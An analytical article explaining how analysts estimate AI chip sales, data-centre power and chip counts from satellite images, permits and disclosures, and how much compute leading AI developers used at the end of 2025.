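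Google now sells TPUs as well as buying them from Broadcom, so an estimate can confuse the price Google pays with the price it charges. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that Google rents out TPUs, sells them for use in customers' own data centres and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google first included TPU sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The bank Morgan Stanley expects a gross margin of 30% on those sales. At that margin, a chip that Google bought for $12,000 would sell for about $17,100, and dividing Google's sales by Broadcom's price would overcount the chips by 43%. Adding the two companies' revenue would count resold chips twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has so far used the price paid to Broadcom, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its cost figures to the average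 price that all TPU customers pay.

Total sales to date are less sensitive to any one quarter. Epoch AI's table, with a later correction for Amazon's chips, adds up to about 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 across the main vendors. Epoch AI's more recent finding of 2.6-fold growth over the following year would put the total at about 30 million by mid-2026. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips supplied half of that total, which works out to roughly 6 million Blackwell chips.

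## Estimating capacity from buildings and electricity

Revenue shows roughly how many chips a company has sold, but not where they are or whether they have been switched on. Analysts can estimate the number of chips at a data centre by dividing the power the site can supply to its computers by the power each chip needs. They can estimate the site's power supply from outside the building, because AI chips need electricity and cooling, and both leave traces there.

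### What is visible from outside

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis do much of this work. Epoch AI publishes its methods and estimates. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, so outsiders can't check it in the same way.

The search for a site usually starts with a news story or company announcement that gives only a rough location. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings with a design they recognised from an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby.

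AI data centres are harder to identify without a news story to start from. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish them from other data centres, although thermal images may show whether a site is in use. This difficulty is a bigger problem for finding secret sites than for measuring a campus that its owner has announced.

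The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Analysts buy commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to count the fans on a cooling unit.

Permit applications provide some of the information that images miss. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Developers often install enough backup power to cover the whole site at peak load, but they increasingly install much less at the largest AI sites. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, though developers can change their plans after filing.

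### From cooling or power supply to IT power

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to its computing load. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to its type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

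The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 MW under the industry's standard rule.

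The estimate depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. It later listed the site at 450,000 H100e as of April 2026, a capacity that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could provide with about 370 MW. The model can't be used on some buildings, such as those with Amazon's standard design, which have no obvious external fans even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

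Analysts can also start from the power supply. They add grid power and on-site generation to get facility power, then divide by the PUE at peak load to get IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, counts 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 MW each at Colossus 1, the data center that SpaceX's AI business built in Memphis, and adds 300 MW from the grid. That makes 498 MW of facility power, or about 356 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, which is enough for about 245,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists 280,000 H100e, and a modest share of newer, more efficient chips would account for the difference.

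Installed generation is often an upper limit on a data centre's capacity, because operators keep spare turbines. According to Epoch AI, data centres draw on average only 60–80% of their power capacity, so an analyst who mistook average electricity use for capacity would undercount the chips by 20–40%.

The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

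### From IT power to chips: Colossus 2

Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, shows how the next step works. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its IT power at 946 MW as of June 2026. The formula is:

chips = IT power ÷ (server watts per chip × overhead)

"Server watts" means one chip's share of everything in its server, including ordinary processors and memory. For the GB200, the rack form of Nvidia's B200 chip, it is 1,833 W. The overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers other computing equipment, such as the switches between servers. So:

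946,000,000 W ÷ (1,833 W × 1.14) ≈ 453,000 chips

At 2.53 H100e each, that is about 1.15 million H100e. The table shows how the answer changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chips | H100e | Change in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GB200, 946 MW of IT power) | 453,000 | 1.15M | |
| 946 MW is facility power, at a PUE of 1.4 | 323,000 | 0.82M | −29% |
| The chips are GB300s (1,944 W) | 427,000 | 1.08M | −6% |
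| The chips are H100s (1,275 W) | 651,000 | 0.65M | −43% |
| The chips are Amazon's Trainium2 (871 W including overhead) | 1,086,000 | 0.71M | −38% |
| Overhead is 1.35 | 382,000 | 0.97M | −16% |
| Overhead is 1.00 | 516,000 | 1.31M | +14% |

The chip model has the largest effect, and a wrong guess can move the two counts in opposite directions. If the site used H100s, it would have 44% more chips but 43% less computing power. The owner and the opening date usually rule out most of the alternatives. Epoch AI infers the chips from what the owner was buying about one quarter earlier, so it assumes B200s for a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025. A 2026 SpaceX site is very unlikely to be full of H100s, and choosing between the GB200 and GB300 changes the result by only 6%, so confusing IT power with facility power is the more serious risk for Colossus 2.

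The chip model matters more when comparing sites with different owners. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. But Abilene had more computing power (1.02 million H100e, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle) because Nvidia's Blackwell chips do more 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Amazon's Trainium2.

Colossus 2 is unusual because its owner later disclosed the number of chips. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and its filing for a stock market listing gives figures for each stage of the site. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more planned GB300s, for a total of at least 440,000. The calculation above comes within 3% of 440,000, but this is weaker confirmation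 than it seems because the power estimate also comes from SpaceX. The filing lists the power of the three stages, totaling about 830 MW. Epoch AI takes this to be server power, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives the estimate of 946 MW.

The physical evidence is a better test. Epoch AI calculated that the site could support about 850 MW of IT power based on its cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on its turbines, 10% and 5% below 946 MW. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* had earlier come even closer. It counted 119 air-cooled chillers in images from August 2025, put their capacity at about 200 MW and concluded that they could serve roughly 110,000 GB200s, the same number the filing gave for the first stage.

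Images can also expose an exaggerated claim. In early 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but the cooling Epoch AI could see was enough for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site has since grown, and by 30 November 2026 Epoch AI listed it at 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100e.

The same conversion works for a whole company that discloses its total power, as OpenAI has done.

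### Accuracy and coverage

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are roughly lognormal, 90% should be within a factor of about 1.5. For computing power, its 80% range is a factor of 1.5 in either direction for most sites and 1.3 for sites that have held the record as the largest. Its 80% range for dates is six months either way for most sites and three months for the record holders.

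These ranges are based on a small number of checks. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same figures, so errors at new sites could be larger. Other trackers also disagree with Epoch AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

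Many sites are missing from the data. Epoch AI estimates coverage by dividing the computing power at known sites by its estimate of the computing power of all chips sold, after allowing for installation time. An older dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers covered only 10–20% of world capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 sites held about 15% of the computing power chipmakers had delivered when its data centre database launched in November 2025. Coverage was 26% in March 2026 and 46% by 3 December, the latter with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of that uncertainty comes from the sales estimates, so a site database isn't a fully independent check on them.

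The total for known sites is therefore a minimum for world capacity, provided that the individual estimates are not too high on average. At the end of November, 99 sites had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Dividing by the coverage estimate of 46% suggests a world total of about 34 GW, and the ends of the coverage range give 20 and 52 GW. These figures are rough because coverage is a share of computing power rather than electrical capacity. The database mostly omits sites that opened before 2024, whose older chips do less computation per watt, so its share of the world's electrical capacity is probably below 46%.

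Changing coverage also distorts growth rates:

apparent growth = true growth × later coverage ÷ earlier coverage

If world capacity grew 1.8-fold between March and December 2026, the total in the database would have grown about 3.2-fold, because coverage rose from 26% to 46%. Epoch AI reduces this problem by adding the history of each newly found site, so an analyst should take the whole series from the latest version rather than compare old releases with new ones. Even then, leaving out older sites makes the early totals too low and estimated growth too high. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find, so the database would understate growth if companies moved towards building many small ones.

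### The largest site

Tracking only the largest site avoids most of this problem, because it requires finding just one data centre at each date. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It rose from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in Ohio in May 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX held the record in between.

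Epoch AI fitted the trend to only ten observations, each with its own error. It randomly varied the sizes and dates 1,000 times, refitting the trend each time, and 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year. It calls this range illustrative because it doesn't cover the chance that a larger site went unnoticed. The trend has held up since June. Extended to 30 November, it gives about 1.46 million H100e, almost exactly Epoch AI's new estimate for Colossus 2.

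The record for electrical power has grown more slowly than the record for computing power, doubling every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference implies that computing power per watt at the largest sites rose by about 40% a year, so a forecaster who assumed that compute and power grow at the same rate would underestimate the computing power of future sites.

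On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Three days later, it listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, in first place, and Prometheus had moved from outside the top five to fourth. That much capacity probably did not start up in three days. Epoch AI updates sites when new images or filings become available, so a jump can reflect months of construction, and the trend matters more than the exact date of a record.

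The June report also projected future openings, which allows an early check on such forecasts. It projected that Abilene would reach 1 million H100e by 1 November, and Epoch AI's November figures match, although they may partly repeat the projection. It projected that Prometheus would reach 1 million by 1 October, but the site was at 770,000 at the end of November. A campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, was due to reach 990,000 by mid-November but was still not among the five largest, so it had less than 769,000. Both delays could still fall within the three-month margin.

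### Announced dates and opening dates

Those projections covered sites already under construction. Developers' announcements are much less reliable. The best systematic evidence on them comes from Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks data centres larger than 50 MW. Of 110 projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late and developers had quietly changed the target dates of another 10%, according to Semafor. If the two groups don't overlap, 64% kept to their original dates. These percentages are shares of projects, not megawatts, so they don't show how much capacity was late.

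Forecasts for 2026 were more pessimistic. Sightline found at least 16 GW due to open worldwide, with about 5 GW under construction and 11 GW only announced, according to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026). Since construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The satellite analysis firm SynMax estimated that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 could be more than three months late, but its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* gives an expected shortfall of at least 4 GW out of 22.6 GW, or 18%. These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts late projects and the second measures capacity missing at the end of the year.

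In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis argue that most of the "delayed" capacity was never realistic and that Sightline missed much of the construction under way. By their count, the two largest cloud companies were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease. A stable forecast can still be inaccurate, though, and SemiAnalysis sells a product that competes with Sightline's.

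Chip sales suggest that Sightline's figures miss some construction and are too low. Chipmakers sold about 18 million H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026, on the estimates in the previous section. At roughly 1,100 H100e per megawatt, those chips need about 16 GW of IT power. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and 5 GW under construction in early 2026. Older buildings and small sites can take some of the remaining chips, but the gap seems too large for them to explain fully. Sightline's figures are more useful for showing how often announced dates slip than for estimating total capacity.

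Plans for individual campuses can slip considerably. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes one example, in Shackelford County.

| Campus | Developer's target | Outcome or later estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 50 MW by September 2025; 100 MW by the end of the year | 25 MW in about October 2025; 50 MW in January or February 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
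| Core Scientific, Denton (Texas) and other sites | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Missed; several Denton buildings had no chillers in late October | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Oracle and OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW in the second half of 2026 | Work visible on one of ten buildings in April 2026; first delivery probably in 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico | Operating in late 2026, later changed to the first half of 2027 | First power in 2029 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

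Analysts picked these cases because they went wrong, so their average delay would be a poor guide to a typical project. Two of the outcomes are also still forecasts. OpenAI and Oracle both said that Shackelford was on schedule.

The cases are more useful for showing which signs of progress to trust. An announcement alone is weak evidence of the opening date, particularly when the developer has never built a data centre. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: control of the land, a definite source of power, and permits. They also look for orders of transformers and other equipment with long waiting times, because these orders require a deposit.

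Once construction starts, installed chillers are a better sign of progress than a finished roof. At the Nebius site, the shell went up very quickly, but the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. At Colossus 2, 119 chillers were in place by 22 August 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to about 19 October, once the turbines looked connected. That was eight weeks later and less than eight months after land clearing began. Few projects will move as fast, because SpaceX's AI business started with an existing warehouse and brought in its own turbines.

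A lack of power can delay a site even when everything else is ready. The New Mexico campus depends on a new gas pipeline, and the developers failed to get the approvals they needed in time, partly because of local opposition. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still projects that the campus will be complete in 2028, with 1,750 MW of IT power. If SemiAnalysis is right about the pipeline, the campus will have no power that year.

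## Estimating how much compute one developer uses

Data centre ownership alone does not show who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large fleets, but each divides its fleet between its AI lab and other uses.

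### Owners and users

Estimates of ownership start from chip sales. Nvidia often says what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that revenue using analysts' estimates, and for 2025 it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google. It checks these shares against the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from the 11% or so that analysts had estimated for 2024, because keeping it at that level would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even though AI was probably driving the growth in that spending.

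Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) together own over 70%, though a separate Epoch AI post puts their share at about two-thirds.

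Adding those totals to estimates of what developers use would count many chips twice. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. These chips belong in Amazon's total as the owner and in Anthropic's as the user. A table that combines owners and users has to subtract the user's chips from the owner's total.

The developer using a data center can also change. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX. The deal left SpaceX's ownership total unchanged but reduced the compute available to its own lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October. If Google rents some of those to its own cloud customers, an analyst could mistakenly count the same chips three times, once each for SpaceX, Google and the customer.

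Leases also complicate ownership. Epoch AI has so far assigned every TPU to Google, but Anthropic now leases TPU equipment from Broadcom for about $161 billion over five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Some of that capacity started running in 2026, so a table that still assigns all TPUs to Google would overstate Google's fleet.

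### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the easiest developer to estimate because it has disclosed its total power capacity for the end of 2023 (0.2 GW), 2024 (0.6 GW) and 2025 (1.9 GW, an estimate). It didn't say whether these figures were for IT power or facility power. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on IT power because the technology industry usually quotes that. In the other 10% of cases, its simulation divides the figure by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power.

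Two smaller adjustments allow for rounding (up to 50 MW either way) and for errors in OpenAI's own total, which Epoch AI thinks is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. The resulting estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

The next step is to work out which chips used the power. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia chips through 2025 and mostly rents them on long contracts, so chips added in earlier years are still in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. The table shows a simplified version based on the disclosed 1,900 MW, Epoch AI's modeled figures for the end of 2024, and an illustrative assumption that Blackwell chips used two-thirds of the power added in 2025.

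| Part of the fleet | IT power | H100e per MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place at the end of 2024 | 600 MW | 640 | 384,000 |
| Hopper chips added in 2025 | 433 MW | 688 | 298,000 |
| Blackwell chips added in 2025 | 867 MW | 1,210 | 1,049,000 |
| Total | 1,900 MW | 911 | 1.73M |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

A longer deployment lag would lower the total, because fewer Blackwells would have been running by December and Blackwell does about 75% more computation per watt than Hopper. But even a large error in the chip mix has a modest effect. If Blackwell chips used only half of the added power, the total would fall by 6%, to 1.62 million. If the 1.9 GW was facility power at a PUE of 1.4, the total would fall to about 1.24 million. That is almost exactly the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which extends further below the median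 than above it largely because of this possibility.

The simulation also assumes that OpenAI's cloud providers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's average customer. If OpenAI got Blackwell chips earlier than most, it had more computing power than estimated.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. As a high estimate, these chips might add 25% to OpenAI's compute. It's debatable whether they should count. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services until April 2026 but has received none since, and it couldn't move the chips to research.

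### OpenAI: from spending to chips

The other route starts from money. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The formula is:

H100e in use = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The rate has to be the one at the end of the year, when the fleet was much larger than its average for the year. If annual spending multiplies by *g* and grows smoothly, then:

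rate at year-end = that year's total × *g* ln *g* ÷ (*g* − 1)

For OpenAI, *g* is 16.3/6.8, or about 2.4. Its spending was therefore running at about $24.5 billion a year at the end of 2025, 50% above the year's total. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 1.64 million H100e, the median in Epoch AI's own spending model. The model's 90% range is 1.14 to 2.41 million, and much of that uncertainty comes from the price. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis surveys implied long-term rental prices of $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour, which would give 1.7 to 2.1 million, but OpenAI was also paying for older contracts signed when prices were higher.

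The two medians for 2025 are within 6% of each other. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives consistency with the spending estimate as one reason for reading the gigawatts as IT power. The spending estimate also can't rule out the other reading, which gives 1.24 million, because that figure is within its range.

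Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 offers a looser check. It mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself. If OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e, that would have been about 13% of the Nvidia computing power sold by the end of 2025, which is consistent with a meaningful amount of revenue.

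The routes agree less well for the end of 2024. The power route gives 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000), and the spending route gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000), which is 32% more. Rounding affects the power estimate more for 2024, since 50 MW is 8% of 0.6 GW but less than 3% of 1.9 GW. The spending route still has larger problems. The smooth-growth formula puts OpenAI's spending at an annual rate of $10.2 billion at the end of 2024, so 506,000 H100e implies a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour.

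The spending estimate would fall to 384,000 if OpenAI paid about $3 an hour, roughly what an H100 rented for in 2023, or if its year-end spending rate was only $7.7 billion. The higher price seems more likely, because that spending rate is barely above the total for 2024, a year in which OpenAI's power capacity tripled. OpenAI would have paid about $3 if a lot of its capacity was still on contracts from 2023, or if the $6.8 billion included storage and other services. Epoch AI prefers the estimate based on power for both years, which seems right because it depends on a direct disclosure for the date in question.

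### Anthropic and a rival's memo

Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity. The best figure comes from OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Since OpenAI was guessing about another company, Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The lower end also covers most of the risk that OpenAI's figure referred to facility power.

Anthropic's fleet includes Amazon's Trainium2, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so Nvidia's sales mix is no guide to it. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 used about 52% of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest of the fleet averaged 977:

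1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% range is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the 1.4 GW figure.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's compute, so an analyst can check whether other evidence suggests an error in that direction. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 at $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo put Anthropic's power at 74% of OpenAI's. If the memo is wrong, the spending figures suggest that OpenAI overstated Anthropic's compute. Deliberate understatement is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatch, though OpenAI could still have made an honest mistake or used a different definition.

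Evidence from sources with other interests is more helpful. Albergotti (October 2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic's models were running on 1 million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, the group of data centres Amazon built for Anthropic. An Amazon engineer said the project needed roughly a gigawatt. Amazon wants to sell Trainium, so it has an interest in a large number. At Epoch AI's figure of 871 watts per chip, 1 million chips need 0.87 GW of IT power. They provide about 660,000 H100e.

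Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon's Indiana and Mississippi campuses suggest 500,000 to 700,000 H100e for Anthropic, which is consistent with that. If the memo was right, the other 0.53 GW came from Nvidia chips, TPUs and any Trainium chips elsewhere, which is plausible given how much Anthropic rented from Google. The Amazon evidence therefore makes a total far below 1 GW hard to believe, but doesn't help much in choosing between 1.2 and 1.6 GW.

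### What Anthropic's filing added

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to list its shares, made its finances public and covered results up to June. An amendment filed on 2 November added the third quarter. According to figures Sacra took from the amendment, compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter and $18.808 billion over the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025.

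Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). An analyst can use a ratio in the filing to separate first-quarter from second-quarter spending in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute spending, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts that revenue at $11.6 billion, so compute spending in the second quarter was about $5.6 billion.

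| Period | Earlier press figure | Anthropic's filings | Filing compared with press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5B | about $2.4B (a third of 2025) | −2% |
| 2025 | $6.8B | $7.33B | +8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $3B | about $3.4B (derived) | +12% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $6B | about $5.6B (derived) | −7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | | $9.86B | |

The press figures were close to those in the filings. The gaps could easily come from rounding or from different definitions, since the filings combine compute with other infrastructure. An 8% error in spending affects the estimated number of chips much less than the uncertainty about price does.

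The filings also help explain why the memo and the spending reports seemed to conflict. Subtracting Anthropic's spending in the first nine months of 2025 from its full-year total leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter, 40% of the total. Averaging that quarter with the next one suggests that Anthropic was spending about $12.6 billion a year around New Year. That is 52% of OpenAI's estimated $24.5 billion, compared with 45% for the full year.

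Late growth therefore closes part of the gap, and cheaper chips could close the rest. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, it must have paid about $1.21 per H100e-hour, roughly 25% less than the $1.60 that 1.74 million H100e implies for OpenAI. That discount is believable for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs. At $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's spending would have paid for 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e, so the memo-based estimate may be slightly high, but the two kinds of evidence no longer look hard to reconcile.

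Analysts who use the filings should look at total spending on compute and infrastructure rather than cost of revenue, which covers serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.38 billion and its total compute and infrastructure bill was $8.95 billion, so an analyst who used cost of revenue would miss almost three-quarters of the compute. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments doesn't show the size of its current fleet either, because most of it is for capacity that suppliers will deliver over many years. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), $69.8 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

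The third quarter is harder to convert into chips. Anthropic does not disclose gigawatts or its mix of chips, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals, at much higher prices than its multi-year contracts. As an example of how high such prices can go, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or $4.50 per H100e-hour.

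If Anthropic paid $1.30 per H100e-hour for all its compute, $9.86 billion a quarter would rent 3.5 million H100e. If it paid $1.30 for long-term capacity and $4.50 for the $5 billion of short-term capacity, the same spending would rent only 2.2 million. Both prices are guesses for Anthropic, but the gap between the results shows why its spending may have grown much faster than the amount of compute it rents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and part of Anthropic's recent growth reflects higher prices.

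### Dividing Google's, Meta's and SpaceX's fleets

For Google and Meta, outsiders know the size of the fleet fairly well but have to guess how much of it the AI lab uses. Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e and estimates that 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes chips that serve Google's Gemini models to businesses, which Epoch AI counts as part of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. It assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

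3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The two lab shares are mostly guesswork. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of shared expenses in 2025, mainly for AI research, which is weak evidence that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research alone. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training work used about 40% of all Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's remark, because adding the compute for the Gemini chatbot and AI search results would leave little for advertising and Google's other internal uses. Google also hasn't said whether "half" refers to chips, power or dollars.

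Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had roughly half of the approximately 1.7 million H100e Meta was running at the end of 2025, with a range from a third to four-fifths. Epoch AI calls this estimate rough, and the evidence for it is limited. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, and analysts said on a podcast that recommenders used 50–60% of its GPUs.

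SpaceXAI's total is much more certain, because SpaceX has disclosed the chips in each phase of Colossus and the lab was their only user in 2025. The main uncertainty is whether any of Colossus 2's second phase was running by December.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | Google's fleet, with a guessed share |
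| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | A rival's memo and Amazon's campuses |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | Meta's fleet, with a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64M | 0.59–0.79M | SpaceX's disclosures |

### The leading developers' share of world compute

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of those chips were running yet. Epoch AI compares the developers' compute with the running chips, which it estimates at 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. With a one-quarter lag, the five developers used 38% of the world's running AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18%.

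A longer lag would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Applying the two-quarter lag to their fleets as well lowers the five developers' total from 6.1 million to about 5.7 million, or 47% of the 12 million. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million would give 51%, but that would be inconsistent because only the 12 million reflects the longer lag.

Errors in the individual estimates could also push the share up. If the errors are independent, the top of the 90% range for the five combined is about 7.5 million H100e, which is 47% of 16 million. A two-quarter lag together with a high DeepMind share would take the total past half. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers might add as much as five percentage points. "Less than half" is therefore probable for the end of 2025, but far from certain.

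There is also reason to think the share was lower. Applying one typical lag to every chip undercounts the chips running when some start much sooner than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which a third of chips start immediately and the rest wait a year. If cumulative sales grow 2.5-fold a year, assuming a one-year lag for every chip implies that 40% of all chips sold are running, while the true figure is 60%. Such an error would make the world total too low and the developers' share too high, although it would also affect the estimates for Google and Meta.

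The estimate covers only five American companies. Epoch AI began with them partly because its researchers know the American industry best, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The remaining compute includes what Chinese developers and smaller labs use, along with compute for recommender systems, image and video generation, and scientific models, so it isn't idle capacity that OpenAI or Anthropic could simply take over.

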